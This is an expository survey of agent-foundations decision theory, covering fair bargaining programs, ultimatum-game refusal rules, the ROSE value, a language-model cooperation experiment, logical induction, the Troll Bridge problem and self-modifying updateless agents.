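In the radio example, two copies of the program trade the radio for $6. If player 2 submits a different program, player 1 keeps the radio and player 2 gets nothing. If player 1 submits a different program, player 2 ensures that player 1 gets no more than $2.

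Slepnev claimed that no group of any size could gain by abandoning the program together. A LessWrong user, benelliott, refuted this in *Freaky unfairness* with a voting game. Three players each nominate one player, and anyone nominated by at least two wins $300. Any two players can guarantee themselves the prize by nominating the same person, so the security value is $300 for every pair and zero for each player alone. By symmetry, the Shapley value is $100 each. But two players who abandon the program together can get $150 each, and the remaining copy of Freaky Fairness can't prevent this.

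No other way of sharing the money would help. To keep every pair from leaving, each pair would have to receive at least $300, so the three pairs' shares would add up to at least $900. That sum counts each player twice, so the players would need at least $450 in total, and they have only $300. Slepnev accepted the correction. His program is still an equilibrium in the ordinary sense, because a player who leaves on their own gains nothing. Groups also gain nothing by leaving if the program uses a division that gives every group at least its security value, but only some games have such a division.

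Treutlein shows that the Nash solution can fail in the same way, because some players may gain by making a separate agreement. Ray and Vohra (2024) address this by requiring the split to satisfy constraints based on what each group could get by leaving. Their solution still maximizes the product of the players' gains over the disagreement point, and it does not subtract what a group could get by leaving from those gains.

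### When the players disagree about what is fair

A utility maximiser that chooses among policies has no reason to stop at a fair split. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers the responder part of $10, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. Yudkowsky's *Ultimatum Game* (2016) explains how a proof-based updateless responder can get $9 from a proposer that uses causal decision theory. The responder searches from the best outcome down and settles on "refuse anything below $9", and the proposer predicts this and offers $9. When both players are updateless, neither has an obvious way to commit first, and Yudkowsky knew of no formal theory that settles the outcome.

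His own informal proposal dates from a 2013 post, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. Suppose two agents play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 2 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. The first agent considers 12 each fair. The second offers to cooperate in only three rounds if the first cooperates in all four, which would give the first agent 9 and the second 14. If the first agent accepts, everyone has a reason to make it this offer, but if it refuses and both defect throughout, they get only 8 each.

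Yudkowsky's solution is to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would under the fair one. For example, if the opponent would get 12 under the split the first agent considers fair, the first agent can accept 10 for itself and 11 for the opponent. Even if the opponent sincerely believes that a split of 11 and 13 would be fair, it gets less than 12, so it gains nothing by claiming a different standard.

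In the ultimatum game, the responder can do this by refusing at random. Suppose it considers $5 fair. If the proposer offers q dollars, where q is less than 5, the responder accepts with probability

p = (5 / (10 − q))^1.01.

Without the exponent, the proposer would expect exactly $5 from any low offer. The exponent of 1.01 lowers that expected amount slightly. The table rounds the probabilities to whole percentages.

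| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer expects | Responder expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.98 | $3.32 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.97 | $2.13 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.96 | $1.24 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.95 | $0.55 |

The responder accepts an offer of $4 with probability just below 5/6. On average, the proposer loses 2 cents compared with offering $5. The responder loses $1.68 compared with receiving its fair share, and 68 cents compared with always accepting the $4. The disagreement costs the responder far more than the proposer, but the proposer has no reason to provoke it.

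The same rule removes the advantage of the program "return 9". If the agent gives way to a demand for 9 55% of the time, the other owner averages $4.95 and would get more by asking for 5. The agent averages only 55 cents, while a utility maximiser would give way every time and get the full dollar. Yudkowsky limits the rule to opponents that someone designed, so, as with Fallenstein's rock, the agent still has to judge why it faces a demand for 9.

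A responder cannot gain by announcing a greedier rule, at least against a proposer that resists threats. In the discussion of *Probabilistic Negotiation*, one reader asked why the responder should not accept with a probability equal to the square of its share. Even a proposer that gave in completely would offer about $6.67, which the responder would accept 44% of the time. The responder would average $2.96, less than the $5 it could have had. Another reader noted that a proposer who commits to a low offer before learning the responder's rule still has the advantage.

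People reject low offers more often than Yudkowsky's rule prescribes. In one set of experiments he cites, responders accepted $4 in 79% of cases, close to the 83% in the table, but accepted $3 in only 45%, so proposers who offered $3 averaged $3.15. Yudkowsky suggests that this harshness may be sensible in a mixed population. Suppose most responders accept $3 with 70% probability, which gives the proposer an expected $4.90, while some lenient ones accept it with 90% probability, which gives an expected $6.30. If more than one responder in 14 is lenient, proposers earn more on average by offering $3 than by offering $5.

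Any such rule wastes money whenever the players disagree. The researcher Stuart Armstrong had proved that some waste is unavoidable, because any fully efficient bargaining solution gives players some incentive to lie about their utilities. He suggested a less wasteful rule, in which each player gets what the other considers fair for it. If one player thinks $5 each is fair, and the other thinks the first should get $4 and the second $6, they receive $4 and $5. Both do better than under random refusal, where they would expect $3.32 and $4.98.

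Armstrong's rule has a weakness. The second player gets $5 whether it says the first deserves $4 or nothing, so it can threaten or hurt the first player without losing anything. Under Yudkowsky's rule, each further reduction also lowers the payoff of the player who demands it. The smaller this penalty, the closer the result is to Armstrong's, so the choice depends on how much the players trust each other to state their standards honestly.

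### Bargaining without rewarding threats

All these rules take either a fair split or a disagreement point as given, and a player may be able to change the disagreement point. Suppose player 1, who owns the radio, also has a button that destroys $4 of player 2's savings at no cost to player 1. If player 1 would press it whenever they fail to agree, the Nash product becomes (p − 2)(14 − p), and the price rises from $6 to $8. Players therefore have an incentive to build such buttons.

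The series of posts that includes *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* looks for a rule without this incentive. It shows how the CoCo (cooperative-competitive) value connects the Nash solution and the Shapley value. Under CoCo, two sides first imagine a contest in which each maximises its own payoff minus the other's, then split the gain from cooperating instead. Being able to make threats helps a side in this contest, so the CoCo price is also $6 without the button and $8 with it.

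In 2022 Diffractor proposed the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction". The calculation puts the players in a random order and assumes that a player will change its action for any payment that leaves it slightly better off than pursuing its own interest. Each player's value is its average payoff over all the orders. Player 1, acting in its own interest, would keep the radio, which is worth $2 to it, so the price is $2 plus a cent in either order. The button doesn't change the price, because pressing it earns player 1 nothing.

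A price of $2 may seem unfair to the seller. One reader asked how an honest baker could make a profit if customers paid a cent for bread the baker would otherwise throw away, and suggested that the baker negotiate before baking. If the ingredients cost $1, a customer who is sure to want the bread would then agree to pay $1.01. The ROSE value therefore depends on when bargaining starts, just as an updateless agent's choice depends on the point from which it judges its policies.

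Diffractor proved that, when one player acts and the other can only pay, this is the only solution that meets five conditions, including that free threats change nothing and that no money is wasted. In other games, a player can still profit from a threat that it carries out only under certain conditions, although the profit no longer grows with the harm threatened. Some games also have several ROSE solutions, so the players must bargain over which one to use.

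### Four means of enforcement among language models

Enforcement does not have to rely on programs that read each other. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four alternatives in games between language models. Tewolde explains how they work in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation. With repetition, the same agents meet again, so each can respond to what the other did. With reputation, agents meet new partners who can see their past actions. With mediation, an agent can let a third party choose its action, and that choice depends on which other agents have done the same. With contracting, agents agree to payments that depend on what each of them does.

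The researchers proved one theorem for all four mechanisms. Each can sustain any outcome that every player strictly prefers to a Nash equilibrium of the game, and can do so in a subgame perfect equilibrium, a stricter kind in which no player gains by deviating at any stage. Like Tennenholtz's theorem, this leaves many outcomes to choose from. In the ten-dollar game, it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to demand $10 and get nothing, so the theorem covers all 45 whole-dollar outcomes in which both players get something, including $9 and $1.

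In the experiment, six language models played one another in five games and made more than 50,000 decisions. A score of 0 means the models did as well as if everyone had defected, and 1 means they reached the cooperative outcome. The researchers also calculated how scores would change if the more successful models became more common.

| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
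| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracting | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Reputation did worse than the other mechanisms. The score was 0.321 when agents saw only their partner's recent history, and 0.227 when they also saw the histories of that partner's earlier partners. Tewolde suggests that agents may find some mechanisms easier to understand. Agents can read the new payoffs directly in a contract, but they have to interpret a reputation. In their written reasoning, the models expressed uncertainty about the other players far more often under reputation than under any other mechanism.

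Tewolde warns that the ranking applies only to these versions of the mechanisms. For instance, agents proposed contracts and mediators and then voted on them, which may have helped those two mechanisms, while the reputation versions gave agents no way to agree on how to interpret a history. The scores measure how close the models came to a cooperative outcome that the researchers defined in advance, so they are evidence about enforcement but provide little evidence about which split the models would choose when several are possible.

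A follow-up experiment tested whether models cooperate more when told how similar they are to their partner, a loose version of the reasoning between copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperation generally rose with the reported similarity. But it changed little when the researchers replaced meaningful similarity scores with arbitrary ones, so the models were responding to a number that might be unrelated to how their partner would act.

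## Using probabilities where proofs are missing

A program that faces an unfamiliar opponent often has to act before it can prove what the opponent will do. *Math for AI safety* points out that FairBot either finds a proof within its limit or does not, but it may need a degree of confidence instead.

Agents that compare utilities have the same trouble, because they can rarely prove the exact utility of every action. Suppose action 1 pays $5, and action 2 pays $100 unless the 10^100th decimal digit of π is 7, in which case it pays nothing. No feasible proof search can determine the digit, so the agent has no entry for action 2 in its table and takes the $5. Someone who treats the ten possible digits as equally likely would value action 2 at $90.

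### Assumptions weighted by length

In 2010 Nesov proposed letting the agent make assumptions. The agent looks for proofs of statements of the form "X and A()=a imply U()=u", where X is any statement, proved or not. In the example, "the digit is not 7" and A()=2 imply U()=100, while "the digit is 7" and A()=2 imply U()=0. The agent weights each utility by the inverse of the length of X, so shorter assumptions count more, and adds up the results for each action.

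Slepnev pointed out that X could be "false". The contradiction 0 = 1 is very short, and together with A()=2 it implies that U() returns a billion, or any larger number. Every action can therefore get an arbitrarily high score. Excluding 0 = 1 would not be enough, because any other contradiction has the same effect and no program can recognise them all.

Nesov accepted the objection but still expected a workaround. One reader mentioned logics in which a contradiction does not imply everything. Another suggested taking the assumptions from the world program. If U() calls a function that returns 0 or 1, the agent can work out its utility for each output and weight each result by the probability of that output. But the agent then needs a source for those probabilities, and an assumption's length is a poor substitute for them. "The digit is 7" is shorter than "the digit is not 7", so Nesov's weights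 favour the less likely assumption.

### True beliefs that mislead the agent

In the discussion of *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Fallenstein considered an agent that uses a function to assign a probability to every action-outcome implication, then takes the action with the highest expected utility. An obvious test of such a function is how much probability it gives to false statements. Fallenstein once thought this test might be sufficient, but then found a function that does well on it and still leads the agent to take the worse action.

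The world is the one from the first section that returns 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for anything else. The function gives 99% probability to "A()=1 implies U()=1" and 99% to "A()=2 implies U()=5". If the remaining 1% goes to a utility of 0 in each case, the agent calculates 0.99 for action 1 and 4.95 for action 2, so it returns 2. That choice makes both implications true, as before. (The remaining 1% matters. If the function had put it on the real payoff of 1,000, action 1 would have scored 10.99 and the agent would have taken it.)

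Slepnev replied that such a function can be both entirely truthful and evil, because a true statement need not be provable. He thought this distinction might be the heart of decision theory. "A()=1 implies U()=1" is true only because of what the agent goes on to do, and PA can prove it only by also refuting A()=1. A proof searcher with a suitable safeguard never finds such a proof before it acts. A function that is only required to be truthful has no such safeguard, and the more information it has about the agent's choice, the more freely it can assign outcomes to the other actions. Probabilities can therefore replace proofs only if they describe what each action would lead to without relying on which action the agent will take.

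### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and improves these probabilities as it runs longer. The statements include claims about the outputs of long computations and about the algorithm's own probabilities.

A traditional argument for the laws of probability is that if a reasoner's probabilities break them, a bookmaker can offer bets that the reasoner will accept and is certain to lose money on. But a bookmaker who has computed a digit of π can also take money from a reasoner who hasn't, and that doesn't make the reasoner irrational. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) explains that this is why logical induction requires only that nobody can exploit the reasoner *easily*.

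The algorithm works like a stock market. Each statement is a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true, and its price on day n is the probability the algorithm gives the statement that day. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes theorems. The defining condition is that no trader who computes in polynomial time and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits. Suppose the market kept charging 50 cents for "this digit is 7", for one hard digit of π after another. A trader could sell all these shares and profit on about nine in ten. Prices must therefore settle near 10 cents, even while the digits are too hard to compute.

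This lets an agent assign a probability to "the opponent cooperates" before it has a proof either way. But the guarantee applies only in the long run, so the early probabilities can be almost anything.

### Actions with probability zero

An agent uses these probabilities to calculate its expected utility conditional on taking an action. Benson-Tilsen saw that spurious reasoning can return here. An agent that knows enough about its own beliefs may deduce that it won't take some action, and so assign that action probability zero. Its expected utility given that action is then zero divided by zero, so any number fits, just as a disproved premise implies any outcome.

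An agent can also choose badly when it gives an action a very small probability. Suppose the agent in the five-and-ten problem believes that it has a one-in-a-million chance of taking the 10, and that this would happen only through a fault that also destroyed the money. Conditional on taking the 10, it expects 0. So it takes the 5, and nothing it sees afterwards contradicts the belief.

The nearest equivalent of the chicken rule is to take any action that has probability zero. Benson-Tilsen warned that in Christiano's framework for probabilities that refer to themselves, this rule may give the action only an infinitesimal probability. A stronger rule is to take any action whose probability is below some threshold ε. Forced exploration goes further by having the agent take a random action with probability ε, so that it gains experience of every action.

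In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that explores by picking a bill at random 1% of the time loses 2.5 cents per round on average. Exploration does far more harm if one of the actions is disastrous. It also makes the agent less predictable, which is a disadvantage with partners who cooperate only if they can predict it. And the agent learns what happens when it acts at random, which may differ from what happens when it acts on purpose.

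### Troll Bridge with probabilities

In the Troll Bridge problem, a troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason. The earlier version of the argument relied on the chicken rule, but it also works for Demski's proof-based agent, which doesn't use that rule. This agent goes through the utilities from best to worst, checks crossing first for each one, and takes the first action that provably leads to the utility it is checking. If PA proves that crossing leads to −10, the agent crosses only if PA also proves that crossing leads to 10 or to 0. PA is then inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that crossing leads to −10, and the agent doesn't cross.

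An agent that uses probabilities should do better. If it thought the bridge had a 1% chance of exploding, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, compared with 0 for staying.

Demski's probabilistic agent gives probability 1 to everything its logic proves and 0 to everything its logic refutes. It crosses if crossing has probability zero, and stays if staying has probability zero. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and stays if the two are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because crossing had probability zero. The agent's logic proves each of the following steps:

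1. Suppose the logic proves that crossing leads to −10, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. Given that it crosses, the agent is certain of −10, whereas staying gives 0. So it did not cross for the sake of expected utility.
3. It crossed because crossing had probability zero. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does lead to −10.

Löb's theorem again removes the supposition, and the agent becomes certain that crossing leads to −10, so it does not cross. It would have crossed safely if it had compared the risk with the gain. The agent would give up the 10 to avoid the explosion however small the loss, even a millionth of a unit.

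Experience doesn't protect the agent either. Demski describes an exploring agent that uses logical induction and faces the problem repeatedly. In this version, the troll also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses at random. The agent may cross safely for a long time, then find the proof and stop crossing. Demski doesn't give the derivation for this case. One reader objected that step 2 works only if the agent already believes everything that is provable. If "provable" means "proved so far", the ordinary form of Löb's theorem does not apply. A bounded form might work instead, but someone would need to check that this agent meets its conditions.

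Agents that learn only from rewards can also fail, if they start out expecting crossing to be bad and the troll punishes their experiments. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* treats this as a milder problem, because it affects only some of these agents. An optimistic agent crosses from the start and keeps crossing. If the troll instead punished every agent that had no record of safe crossings, no agent could build up a record, and it would be hard to blame the agent.

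### What it takes to cross

Each proposed escape gives up something that the argument uses.

| Proposed escape | What the agent gives up | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Learn from experience without logic | Reasoning from proofs | The problem returns if the agent comes to believe strongly in a logic like PA |
| Treat proofs as strong evidence | Certainty about what it has proved | More accurate beliefs lead to a worse decision |
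| Judge actions by something other than conditional probability | The rule that a proved implication settles what an action would lead to | The agent may cross, but nothing requires it to |
| Reject proofs that run backwards from an action to its causes | The use of every valid proof | Someone has to define causes among mathematical facts |
| Cross without thinking it through | The use of all its reasoning | The agent must know when to stop |

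Demski calls the second escape unprincipled. If the connection between proofs and beliefs is looser, traders in the market can make small profits. By every standard for good beliefs, the connection should therefore be tighter, but tightening it brings back the bad decision.

The fourth escape uses an idea from causal diagrams. In such a diagram, one finds the effects of an action by cutting the arrows that lead into it and following only those that lead out. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* recommends this kind of reasoning but acknowledges that logic has no good equivalent yet.

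Some readers thought the agent needed no escape. One argued that it correctly describes the kind of agent it is, since an agent with this code would cross only if its logic were inconsistent. Another accepted this conclusion for an observer who sees the agent step onto the bridge, but not for the agent while it is deciding. The second reader seems to have the better case, at least for the probabilistic agent, because that agent's certainty of an explosion comes entirely from an argument that assumes it will accept the conclusion.

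### Choosing a policy early

An agent that keeps improving its beliefs until it acts can also learn too much, as in the agent simulates predictor problem. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, which Demski posted in 2017, divides the agent's thinking into two stages. To act on day n, the agent first uses its beliefs from a much earlier day, f(n), to choose a policy, a program that takes the beliefs of day n and returns an action. It then runs that policy on its day n beliefs. f(n) might be the logarithm of n. With logarithms to base 2, the agent would use its beliefs from day 20 to choose the policy for about day one million. The agent also occasionally picks a policy at random, in a way that can't be predicted from its early beliefs.

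An agent using this method eventually takes the 10 in the five-and-ten problem, because it learns by exploring what each policy earns. It pays in a counterfactual mugging where Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin, as long as the digit is too hard for the early stage to compute. It takes one box in the agent-simulates-predictor problem if the predictor has time to reproduce the early choice. It refuses to pay the researcher who can predict both the agent and the scandal, because paying doesn't change the chance of a scandal.

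In another example, a creator runs an agent only after predicting that it will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting them to never existing. It plants them if the early stage chooses the policy before working out that the agent exists.

Shortening a proof search does not achieve the same thing. To stop early and take one box, a proof-based agent would have to find a moment at which it can prove both that the predictor could still follow its reasoning and that the predictor makes no false predictions. Such a moment probably doesn't exist, because of the bounded form of Löb's theorem. A market, by contrast, can come to trust a predictor with a stronger logic without proving that the logic is sound.

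Demski could only guess at the result in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A plausible policy is for an agent to cooperate with slightly higher probability than it expects its opponent to. Two agents with this policy push each other towards cooperation, but they are not quite in equilibrium, since either could gain by cooperating slightly less.

Demski sketched a proof that policy selection does not solve Troll Bridge. In the sketch, the early stage eventually finds the Löbian argument, however slowly f(n) grows, and the agent stops crossing. Christiano was doubtful and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's money strongly favoured crossing. Demski expected the trader to lose everything once the proof appeared, but agreed that the argument needed a more careful check.

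The choice of f remains arbitrary. An earlier stage lets the agent pay in muggings with digits that are easier to compute, but it relies on cruder beliefs. Richard Ngo suggested letting a still earlier stage, f(f(n)), decide how to use the beliefs of day f(n). Martín Soto replied that this adds protection against learning too much, but also gives more power to beliefs that may be silly. Demski thought human judgement about which facts to disregard would be a better guide than any formula. An AI system could give up control to beings that don't exist if it disregards too much, or miss chances to cooperate if it disregards too little.

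### Updateless agents that keep their own design

An agent that can edit its own code might abandon its decision theory. A property "tiles" if an agent that has it is not motivated to remove it. Earlier work studied agents that had to prove their actions met some standard. Löb's theorem was a serious obstacle because an agent reasoning in PA can't generally prove that a successor that relies on PA will be right. Stuart Armstrong noticed that Löb's theorem fails if "highly probable" replaces "provable".

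Demski and colleagues used probabilities to sketch three theorems about updateless agents. The first concerns UDT1.1, which chooses its whole policy at once. The theorem's main assumption is a form of fairness, which means that a policy's expected utility depends only on how the agent ends up behaving. A policy that includes rewriting the agent's code then has the same value as one that produces the same behaviour without rewriting it. UDT1.1 therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself, although it may be indifferent.

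The authors find this unsatisfying because a single calculation settles everything, so the agent never has to trust its future decisions. A realistic agent can't predict exactly what its future self will do and has to trust it on more general grounds. UDT1 is closer to a realistic agent because it chooses one response at a time, but it can fail to coordinate with itself, as when it settles for $10 in the coin example although $20 was available.

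The second theorem shows that UDT1 never strictly prefers to modify itself if the decision problem is fair and contains no such traps. But assuming that the traps are absent comes close to assuming that the agent's choices are good. The third theorem relies more on the agent's reasoning about itself. The agent knows that its later choices will follow UDT1's rule, but doesn't need to know which actions the rule will select. But the theorem severely restricts self-modification, since each change can affect the response to only one observation and can't force any further changes.

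The third theorem also requires the agent to expect its later choice to be worth at least as much as the best one it could specify now. The paper compares this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The agent must also reason about its own probabilities, including probabilities inside other probabilities, and the known framework for doing this consistently is not computable in practice.

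Logical induction might provide more realistic beliefs, but its early prices are a poor basis for an updateless choice. Demski and colleagues want an agent to use new information, including what it learns by thinking, unless it has a good reason not to. They illustrate this with a variant of counterfactual mugging in which Omega's coin has an unknown bias and the agent sees some practice tosses before Omega asks for $10 on heads or pays $100 on tails. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after those particular tosses, the agent should learn from them and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega averages over all the tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should pay regardless of which ones it saw.

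A policy for such an agent would have to respond to its complete set of beliefs. But on any day the market prices only finitely many statements, and a statement listing all those prices is much longer than any of the priced statements, so it has no price itself. Sam Eisenstat has proposed extra rules for beliefs about these very long statements. Demski and colleagues conjecture that such rules, with further conditions on how beliefs about short statements carry over to long ones, would allow UDT1 to work with logical induction and lead to a more realistic theorem.
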